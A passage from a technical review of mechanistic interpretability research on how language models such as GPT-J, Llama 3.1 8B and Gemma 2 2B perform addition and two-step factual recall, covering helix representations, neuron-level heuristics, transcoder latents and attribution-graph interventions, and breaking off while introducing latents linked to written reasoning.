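with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry of $B(a)$ grows in a straight line, and each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the structure with four circles a generalized helix. The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream.

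The periods come from a frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360. This part of the evidence is fragile, because the period-2 signal disappears when the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360, and the period of 100 was chosen partly because people count in base 10.

The interventions are more convincing. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix for the original one, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They compared this with copying the whole original activation, with its nine main directions of variation (principal components), and with a nine-term polynomial in $a$. The figures are for the best layer:

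| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. In the last three tasks the principal components did better, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

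To add, GPT-J has to combine two helices. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers, because adding two numbers on a circle is like turning a clock hand by one angle and then by the other. Trigonometry offers a way to do it:

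$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like this one but could not isolate that computation in the model. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for $a + b$ accounts for less of the last token's effect. They think Llama probably uses a modified method.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and they give the most detail on Llama 3 8B. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", cover all four basic operations.

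They first used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLPs that matter, and set everything else to its average activation. To see how much of the model's behaviour survived, they calculated

$$F(c) = \frac{L(c) - L(\emptyset)}{L(M) - L(\emptyset)}$$

where $L$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit. $M$ is the whole model, $c$ keeps only the selected components, and $\emptyset$ has every component at its average. The selected components scored 0.96 out of 1. This doesn't mean that they got 96 percent of the problems right, since the right answer can come close to the largest logit and still lose.

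Linear probes could read the answer reliably only at the last token, and only from layer 16 onwards. In these layers, about 200 neurons per MLP (1.5 percent) were enough for the task. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for many pairs of numbers and found recognisable patterns. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For "226 − 68", it raises the logit of the answer, 158, along with those of nearby numbers. Other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers that include 158, and the combined boost is largest for 158.

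They call each such rule a heuristic and the whole collection a bag of heuristics. To classify neurons automatically, they compared the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that a rule predicts, and counted the neuron as implementing the rule if the overlap was more than 0.6. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. The percentage depends on the threshold and on the list of rules, which they drew up by looking at the neurons.

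Nikankin and colleagues also report that ablating a few of the heuristics that apply to a prompt greatly reduces accuracy at every stage of training they examined, and they conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely. The ablations show that the model needs the ablated neurons, but ablating them would do the same damage if they were parts of a Clock algorithm.

### Where the two accounts agree

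In both accounts, the calculation happens at the last token, in the MLPs of the middle and later layers, and uses only a small share of the neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark set 99 percent of GPT-J's neurons to their averages, the model still got 80 percent of the prompts right. They described the inputs of the remaining neurons with curves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$ that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Replacing the true inputs with these curves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

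A neuron that fires whenever a sum ends in 5 can be described as a heuristic about last digits or as a reading from a circle with period 10, so much of the disagreement is about terminology. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2026) favors the heuristic description and argues that models learn the simplest shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit. One such shortcut, working out the sum's last digit from the last digits of the two inputs, is correct for every sum.

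Some neurons fit one account better. A signal with period 100 is as strong for 50 to 80 as for 150 to 180, so the neuron that fires only for 150 to 180 must use something else, perhaps the straight-line part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that some Llama neurons in the earlier study look different from those in GPT-J, and that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that work together.

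### Working out 36 + 59

On a circle with period 10, the number 36 is six tenths of a turn from zero, or 216 degrees, and 59 is nine tenths, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 degrees after subtracting a full turn. That is half the circle, so the sum ends in 5, and finding this digit doesn't require carrying a one.

The period-10 signal is the same for 15, 85 and 95, but a coarse signal for size can separate them. If that signal places the answer within four of 95, the answer is between 91 and 99, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

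The coarse signal alone would not be enough for accurate addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, added positions along the line and picked the nearest number. The line fitted very well ($R^2 = 0.997$), but this method got fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80 percent.

A simplified version of the helix account shows how the signals might combine. Suppose each period gives a candidate answer $y$ a score that is highest when $y$ matches the sum on that circle, and that all four periods count equally:

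$$S(y) = \sum_{T \in \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi (y - 95)}{T}$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

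The real weights are not equal, but the model's mistakes follow much the same pattern as this table. The highest-scoring wrong answer below 100 is 85, which is off by ten, while 94 scores far lower. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9 percent were ten too high. They ruled out a failure to carry as the explanation for the low answers, because these were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

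Feucht and colleagues found an ambiguity similar to the tie between 95 and 195. When they moved the sum for "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, Llama 3.1 8B became more likely to answer 114 as well as 14, and for some questions the larger number became the more likely answer. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in month problems because those problems never require it.

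### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues also identified the neurons behind this sum. They first searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carry the answer. They adjusted these directions until copying an activation along them from one prompt into another made the model give the first prompt's answer. For addition, this took 16 dimensions, just after the MLP in layer 18.

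They then looked for the neurons that write to this space. If $d$ is the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream and the columns of $R$ span the 16 dimensions, the score is

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^{T} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A neuron scores 1 if its output lies entirely inside the space, and a random direction would score about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Apart from one neuron for hours, the ones that matter for hours, months and weekdays are all among these 28. Setting them to zero had a large effect on every task (accuracy in percent, with offsets of up to one cycle for the last three):

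| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons at zero | All other neurons in layer 18 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |

The last column is stronger evidence because zeroing neurons can also do general damage. With only the 28 neurons active in the layer's MLP, the model still got most of the sums right. Its remaining errors were mostly on large numbers, so the cutoff probably missed some neurons with long periods. The other layers were intact throughout, and without the 28 neurons the model still got 24 percent of the sums right, compared with half a percent for guessing.

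Each neuron has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, both in when it fires and in the direction it writes. Neurons with the same period each add a small vector on that period's circle, and the total points to the answer. The two neurons with period 2 respond to odd and even sums, and zeroing just these two shifts some of the model's probability to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. In the table for 36 + 59, removing the period-2 column likewise shrinks the gap between 95 and 94 from 2.88 to 0.88.

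Unlike GPT-J's neurons, each of Llama's makes two weighted sums of its input, called gate and up, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a nonlinear function. In the hours task, neuron 8887 has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and an up value that responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The product is large only when both conditions hold. Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 neurons for hours, months and weekdays separate the two numbers in this way, while for plain addition every neuron mixes both numbers in both parts. The trigonometric identity above also consists of products, so a gated MLP might be able to compute it more directly than GPT-J can.

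These results support the helix account more than the bag of heuristics, at least for layer 18. Single neurons look like separate rules, but together they produce a point on a circle. However, to steer the model to a chosen sum along the periodic directions, Feucht and colleagues had to use ten times the natural strength, and some prompts still hardly responded. The later layers may therefore also use information that these directions don't carry.

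### Latents that copy single neurons

None of the results on the helix, the heuristics or the 28 neurons needed a dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a transcoder mostly reproduces the 28 neurons one by one, although it could in principle combine several of them into a single latent, such as one for "sum ends in 5".

They call a latent a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. For a latent with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$, there has to be a neuron $i$ with

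$$\cos\!\left(e,\ w^{i}_{\text{up}} \pm w^{i}_{\text{gate}}\right) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(d,\ w^{i}_{\text{down}}\right) > \tau$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The vector $w_{\text{down}}$ is the neuron's output, and $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7. The encoder has two possible matches because the neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a latent can copy either side. For a random direction in Llama's residual stream, the best match among all the neurons in layer 18 would be only about 0.07, so a value of 0.7 can't be an accident.

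Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features are a minority of the latents but on average fire more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, they make up 5.9 percent of the dictionary and 57.9 percent of its activity. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1 and 82.8 percent. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

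For the arithmetic test, they used three transcoders for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B: their own TopK transcoder with 262,144 latents, and two Llama Scope transcoders with 32,768 and 131,072. They selected latents with the same score and cutoff they had used to select the 28 neurons, which gave 50, 48 and 87 latents respectively. These latents cover the same periods as the neurons.

Of the 87 latents from the wider Llama Scope transcoder, 63 have a decoder with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to one of the neurons. Across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of these close copies have an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their neurons. The other 24 latents are weaker matches, especially in their encoders, and only 10 of them activate on sums.

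Shabalin and Piotrowski then subtracted the latents' contributions from the MLP's output:

| Removed | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 weaker matches | no noticeable change |
| The 63 close copies | 75.2% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing the 87 latents is therefore almost as harmful as removing the 28 neurons. (The 23.6 percent comes from this repeat of the original test, which had given 24.1 percent.) This is good causal evidence that latents selected for addition take part in it. There is no such evidence for Tahimic and Cheng's latents for correct code.

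According to the paper's main text, removing neuron features alone lowers accuracy to 30.6 percent, but the appendix gives that figure for removing all 87 latents. Removing only the close copies still leaves three quarters of the sums right. The copies are therefore useful to the model, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's description of them as "causally necessary" seems too strong. Subtracting twice the copies' contribution, which reverses it, lowers accuracy to 43.7 percent.

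They also dismiss the 24 weaker matches as artifacts of incomplete training, because removing only these has no effect. But removing them together with the copies causes a drop 45 percentage points larger than removing the copies alone. At most ten of the weaker matches can be responsible, since the rest don't activate on sums. The two groups' contributions may simply add up. If the right answer leads by 10 and the groups contribute 8 and 3 to that lead, the model still answers correctly after losing either group, but not after losing both. Removing the 63 copies along with ten other active latents from the same layer would show whether the weaker matches have a different effect from other latents.

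#### What a copied neuron means

If the latents for addition copy neurons, the transcoder adds little here, since researchers could have read the periodic patterns directly from the MLP. But a latent that matches a neuron corresponds to a real part of the model. In other latents, a pattern could come partly from how the dictionary learned to compress activations.

The copies are also inexact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, and only on texts where the neuron also fires. If the same is true in Llama, the copies miss much of the neurons' weaker activity, which could help explain why removing the copies does less damage than removing the neurons.

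Despite the copying in the arithmetic case, some transcoder latents do more than copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases and found that the best latent for each fired on the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best neurons did so in almost none. The transcoder for Gemma 3 4B also combines two to four neurons into cleaner latents for the colour red.

#### Variation between training runs

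A latent is more credible if it reappears when someone retrains the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a latent as shared if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched its own with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Dictionary width | Shared latents | Share of dictionary | Shared latents that are neuron features |
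|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 9,800 | about 30% | 78% |
| 128K | 16,500 | about 13% | 67% |
| 1M | 22,000 | about 2% | 48% |

A wider dictionary adds hundreds of thousands of latents, but very few of these are stable. In the TopK transcoders tested, many of the rest stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, but in the one JumpReLU transcoder tested, most of the active latents moved a long way. Both Llama Scope transcoders use JumpReLU, so the TopK result may not apply to the 24 weaker matches.

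The experiment didn't include the arithmetic latents. A second run would probably find most of the close copies again, since they are neuron features, but the weaker matches are less certain to reappear. Gould and colleagues addressed this variation between runs by averaging their mod 10 latents over 100 runs. A study that names one latent from one dictionary lacks this safeguard, unless the latent also matches a neuron or passes a causal test.

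### Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku

None of these studies traces addition in Gemma, and Gemma can't use Llama's method unchanged. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B reads each digit as a separate token. It therefore has to combine "3" and "6" into 36 before it can use a helix for two-digit numbers. It also writes the answer one digit at a time. For 36 + 59, the first token is the 9 of 95, and to output 9 rather than 8, the model must already have computed that 6 + 9 is at least ten. The period-10 calculation doesn't use this carry. A search for addition latents in Gemma 2 2B should look separately at the tokens where the model predicts the first and second digits.

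The public transcoders make attribution graphs for such sums possible, although automatic annotation of arithmetic graphs is still coarse. In graphs that Shabalin and Piotrowski built for Gemma 2 2B on short passages of ordinary text, 43 to 49 percent of the latents in the late layers were neuron features, depending on how many latents they kept, compared with 10 to 17 percent in the early layers. A graph of a sum would probably contain many neuron features too. Graphs from Gemma 2 2B's cross-layer transcoder need more caution. The more a latent in this transcoder writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski take as preliminary evidence that the links between layers don't reflect the model's own computation.

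Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, has addition latents that look more like entries in a lookup table. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that one of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. They also found a separate route for the rough size of the answer, a split that resembles the one in the worked sum. A complete table for last digits would need 55 such latents, one for each unordered pair of digits, whereas a circle with period 10 needs only two dimensions. Training a sparse dictionary might still favour the table, because it needs only one active latent per sum. The lookup latents could therefore be how a dictionary represents a periodic signal. In Llama, however, the transcoder latents kept the periodic patterns of the neurons, so the two models may also differ in how they add.

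### Addition in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has some of the parts that addition would need. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in it and in Pythia-1.4B, and its greater-than circuit can shift its cutoff to match the start year. But neither part has to combine two numbers that both vary, because a successor head always adds one and the greater-than circuit only has to identify numbers above the start year.

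Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Zhou and others, who found that periodic signals were critical for addition in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on arithmetic. The finding shows that the architecture can learn to use such signals for addition, but not that the original model does.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trains cross-layer transcoders and draws attribution graphs, which could be used to study addition more closely. They tested it on GPT-2. The earlier uses of cross-layer transcoders they list include a replication of the greater-than mechanism but no work on addition. A graph for a sum would mean little unless GPT-2 small gets such sums right more often than chance. Adding one or two to a small number would be a sensible place to start, since a successor head might be enough to add one but not two.

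## Do latents carry an intermediate result that the model never writes?

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas first and then of its capital, Austin. A language model might do the same, with some of its latents representing Texas even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Or it might go straight from "capital" and "Dallas" to "Austin", since these words often occur together in text. Both would give the same answer, so we can't tell from the output which one the model did.

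An attribution graph can show both routes. The two-step route runs from the token "Dallas" through latents for Texas to "Austin", and the direct route bypasses those latents. To measure how much a connection contributes, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define a quantity called attribution flow:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{c_{s \to t}}{v_t} \, A_t$$

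Here $v_t$ is the strength of a unit $t$, $c_{s \to t}$ is the part of that strength that comes from an earlier unit $s$, and $A_t$ is what $t$ adds to the output score. They use it for neurons, but the arithmetic is the same for latents. Suppose a Texas latent has a strength of 8, of which 6 comes from "Dallas", and adds 4 to the logit of "Austin". The route from "Dallas" through this latent accounts for $6/8 \times 4 = 3$ of that logit. If "Dallas" adds only 1 by other routes, the two-step route contributes more.

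The graph describes a substitute network, so an experimenter still has to test the original model. One way is to suppress its Texas latents and strengthen its California latents. If the model looks up the capital of whichever state the latents represent, it should now answer "Sacramento". If it goes straight from Dallas to Austin, the answer shouldn't change.

### Replacing Texas with California in Gemma 2 2B

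Anthropic's researchers reported the two-step route in closed models in 2025. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with their open library, *circuit-tracer*. They labelled the latents in the Dallas graph by hand and found some for Texas. They then found latents for California in a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original strength.

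The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1 to 8.7 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3 percent. "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities, came second. General damage to the model could have made "Austin" less likely, but it would be unlikely to favour "Sacramento". However, the negative strength is artificial, as it was for Claude's error latent.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* has a public version of the hand-labelled Dallas graph. The graph's Texas group has six latents from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas".

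The library also supports Llama 3.2 1B, and its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a notebook of graphs for that model. But both case studies in the paper use Gemma 2 2B, so they don't show that a state swap works in Llama.

### An intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested whether the Dallas result holds more widely in Gemma 2 2B. They wrote 100 prompts of the same form, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country, as in "The capital of the country containing Munich is". For each prompt, they built a graph from the Gemma Scope transcoders and kept the roughly 40 to 80 most influential latents.

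GPT-5 mini then described each latent from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. In a second stage, it sorted the descriptions into named groups. Patel and colleagues compared the group names with the expected state or country and corrected the matches by hand.

The pipeline found the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable latent that the pipeline failed to group. The third graph had no such latent, which could mean that the model reached the answer without the intermediate step or that a latent's influence was below the cutoff.

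Patel and colleagues found that setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its strength raised it, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong. On the prompts it got wrong, the model may have represented the right state too weakly to determine its answer. The text gives the direction of these effects but no average size.

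#### Would the pipeline have named Texas anyway?

GPT-5 mini can infer Texas from Dallas, and its input included the prompt both when it described the latents and when it grouped them. For grouping, the input also included the studied model's three most likely answers. Patel and colleagues instructed it to take group names from the descriptions, not the prompt, but also not to drop intermediate reasoning steps from the names. The second instruction might have made it more likely to call a vague group "Texas".

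The intervention only partly answers this concern. Suppose the group called "Texas" contained latents for Dallas, or for capital cities in general. Setting it to zero would still make "Austin" less likely, and doubling it could make "Austin" more likely. The result shows that the group helps to produce the answer, but not that it represents Texas.

One way to check the names would be to give GPT-5 mini the latents from the Dallas graph with the Oakland prompt. If it still named a group "Texas", the name would have to come from the latents.

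### Swapping every pair of states

Swaps test the label better, because the new answer has to match a particular state. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders to run them for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states in Gemma 2 2B.

They named latents by fixed rules. They also measured each latent in a graph on four or five extra prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and usually named it after the word where it was most active. A latent called "Texas" therefore had to respond to that word in the extra prompts and also be active on the Dallas prompt, which doesn't contain the word. A language model wrote the extra prompts, so expectations could still affect which concepts were available as names.

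For each swap, they suppressed latents for the original state and amplified those for the new one. A swap counted as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new capital.

| Latents changed | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |
| Best combination and strength for each pair | 72.8% |
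| Random latents, best strength for each pair | 0.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to the intermediate step, because latents for the capital can push the answer directly. Birardi and Paulo emphasise the 72.8 percent, but that figure uses the best of seven combinations for each pair, chosen after the results were known. The random latents had only three attempts per pair, although this can't explain such a large gap. On the other hand, the 24.1 percent comes from using an amplification factor of 20 for every pair. Most successful swaps in the tuned experiment needed a factor near 2.4 or 6.9, so state latents alone might do better with a smaller factor.

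The low figure for cities is surprising, since changing the city should also change the state if the model works in two steps. Perhaps the state latents depend directly on the city information in the token's vector and only weakly on the city latents.

Some failed swaps still look like two-step recall. In one swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. Nevada and Vermont rarely worked as the new state, probably because Gemma gives their capitals a low probability even without an intervention.

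In three of the four sets of prompts that Birardi and Paulo tested, interventions on random latents suppressed the original answer more than interventions on the labelled ones. But the interventions on random latents didn't make the model choose the intended new answer. Lowering the probability of "Austin", as Patel and colleagues did, is therefore much weaker evidence than making the model produce "Sacramento".

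They also used the hand-labelled Dallas graph to try to make the model answer "Austin" for the other 49 states. This worked for 38 states with the human labels and 40 with the automatic ones. It worked for none when the human labels were shuffled, and for only six with the 100 most influential latents, chosen without labels. The human-labelled swaps amplified about four latents on average, while the automatic ones amplified 97. Since the human annotation has no group for Austin, the human-labelled swaps probably changed the answer through the state.

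#### Authors, founders and painters

The strength of the intermediate step varies a lot between subjects. Birardi and Paulo tested three other kinds of two-step recall and reported how often changing only the intermediate latents redirected the answer:

| Task | Intermediate step | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Character to author | Book | 63.3% |
| Product to founder | Company | 9.1% |
| Painting to painter's first name | Painter | 1.1% |

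The painting task is a poor test because the painter's name already includes the answer, the first name. In the product task, company latents sometimes represented a product instead. One attempt to switch the model from Windows to Oculus made it predict "Rift", the name of a headset, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name.

Patel and colleagues also looked for unstated concepts in ordinary text. They annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 choose ten for review, and considered two of them interesting. One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Latents related to rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water, and a longer continuation read "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest the model was planning ahead, but they did not intervene on the river latents,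 which may have been active without affecting the choice of "Fork".

### The same task in neurons

Arora and colleagues found a similar two-step route in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B without using a dictionary. For the Dallas question, their attribution method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand using automatic descriptions. Two of the 23, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21, concern Texas. When they suppressed both, the model answered with the capitals of other states. This effect is more specific than a drop in the probability of "Austin", because the model still named a state capital.

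They also changed a single neuron in layer 23, described as firing on "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the 50 questions tested, changing its strength could switch the model's most likely answer from the capital to the state, which is the intermediate result. This fits the idea that the model has already found the state and depends on the neuron to get from there to the capital.

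Choosing neurons by their descriptions leaves some room for expectation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons automatically by what they respond to and what they do. For each pair of neurons on each prompt, they calculate the similarity $a$ of the input tokens that drive them and the similarity $b$ of their effects on the possible answers. They combine the two as

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

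and average the result over prompts. If two neurons have very similar inputs ($a = 0.9$) but different effects ($b = 0.1$), they score only 0.18, so neurons need to match in both respects.

A language model then describes each group, and a second model tries to predict the group's inputs and effects from the description. For the Texas group, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.997 for effects on the answers and 0.871 for inputs. A description that named Texas only because the reader expected it would probably give much worse predictions of the group's behaviour.

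Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on Gemma's neurons for the same 100 prompts. GPT-5 mini placed 60.2 percent of the transcoder latents in a group but only 21.6 percent of the neurons. For the Burlington prompt, it found a Vermont group among the latents and none among the neurons.

The percentages make the difference look larger than it is. The average graph had 148 neurons and 45 latents, and the extra neurons had less influence, so they were less likely to be relevant. In absolute numbers, GPT-5 mini grouped slightly more neurons (32 per graph) than latents (27). The latents may still be easier to label, but an intermediate step can be visible in Llama's neurons without a dictionary.

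### Intermediate values in sums

A Texas latent can contribute to two-step recall even if it responds only to individual words. Patel and colleagues give an example whose description mentions Texas and Texas place names. The word "Dallas" may be enough to activate it, whether the question is about a capital or a football team. The model later combines this information with "capital". A calculation such as $(4 + 5) \times 3$ is a stricter test because no single token determines the intermediate value, 9.

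None of the studies above tests a sum with several operations. The closest evidence is from Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B, given "six months after August", represents the sum 8 + 6 = 14 without writing it. They studied directions and neurons, not latents, so their result shows that Llama can carry an unwritten sum but not that a latent represents it.

#### Why automatic labels miss the calculation

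The pipeline that worked so well for capitals was of little use for arithmetic. Patel and colleagues applied it to about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers, such as $114 + 405$, and had a language model classify the names of the resulting groups:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Particular input tokens, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number the model is about to write | 542 | 29% |
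| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The two graphs shown have groups with names like "year digits" and "digits and currency". Neither has a group for carrying or for the rough size of the answer, though Gemma may well compute both.

This probably has to do with the texts used for labelling. The texts that activate a Texas latent mention Texas, so the label is obvious. A latent for sums that end in 5 might also fire on many unrelated numbers, and ordinary text contains few sums that would reveal the pattern.

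The usual quality scores don't reveal the problem. Given a group's description and ten latents, a language model picked the one that belonged to the group in 87 percent of arithmetic cases, where guessing would get 10 percent. Patel and colleagues conclude that the score measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains the calculation. The same limit applies to their comparison with 15 human-annotated graphs, where the automatic groups scored 93.4 percent on this test and the human ones 66.6 percent.

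#### A test for the unwritten 9

Contrastive selection would avoid the need for labels. The following prompts separate the intermediate value from the inputs and the answer:

| Prompt | Intermediate value | Answer | Should a latent for the intermediate 9 fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4 + 5) × 3 | 9 | 27 | yes |
| (2 + 7) × 3 | 9 | 27 | yes |
| (4 + 5) × 2 | 9 | 18 | yes |
| (4 + 2) × 3 | 6 | 18 | no |
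| 30 − 3 | none | 27 | no |

The closing bracket is a natural place to look for the sum, since the model has seen both numbers by then. But the model may not add them until the equals sign, just as models seem to delay looking up a variable's value.

Even a latent that passes this test might not affect the answer, because the model could multiply first and add $12 + 15$ without using the 9. To find out, one could replace the latents for 9 with those for 6 from $(4 + 2) \times 3$ and see whether the answer changes from 27 to 18. Replacing 9 with 8 would be a poor choice in Gemma, which writes one digit at a time, because 27 and 24 both begin with 2.

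### Two-step recall in GPT-2 small

These studies of two-step recall don't include GPT-2 small either. Draye and colleagues show an attribution graph for GPT-2 on the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which needs only one step. The graph has a replacement score of 0.77, meaning that about three quarters of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through latents rather than through the transcoder's errors. So the tools to test GPT-2 on a two-step prompt about capitals already exist.

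The first check is whether GPT-2 small correctly completes a separate prompt for each fact, such as "Dallas is a city in the state of" and "The capital of Texas is". If it fails either one, its failure on the combined question isn't evidence about intermediate steps. If it completes both but still fails the combined question, it may be unable to combine the facts. For cities where it answers the combined question correctly, the state swap would show whether it gets the capital by way of the state or directly from the city.

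## Do latents that fire on written reasoning represent reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, can produce thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, writes that the approach may be wrong, and starts again. Its developers also trained smaller open models on such text, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

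Written reasoning contains many phrases like "Wait, let me check". A latent that fires on these phrases might represent a step in the reasoning, such as going back to look for a mistake, or it might respond only to the wording. The two are hard to tell apart because a model that goes back to check usually writes that it is doing so.

### Latents chosen with ten reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that some latents in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B represent reasoning. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the output of layer 19. Half of the billion training tokens came from chat conversations and half from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.

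They compared DeepSeek-R1's working with ordinary written solutions to the same problems, and picked ten expressions that are more typical of the working: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then gave each latent $i$ a ReasonScore:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(N)}$$

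$R$ contains the tokens from two before to three after any of the ten expressions, and $N$ contains all other tokens. $\mu_i$ is the latent's average strength. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over the ten expressions. A latent that fires near only one of them has $H_i = 0$ and can't score above zero. A latent that is equally active near two of them has $H_i = \log 2 / \log 10 = 0.30$, which cuts the first term to 43 percent of its value.

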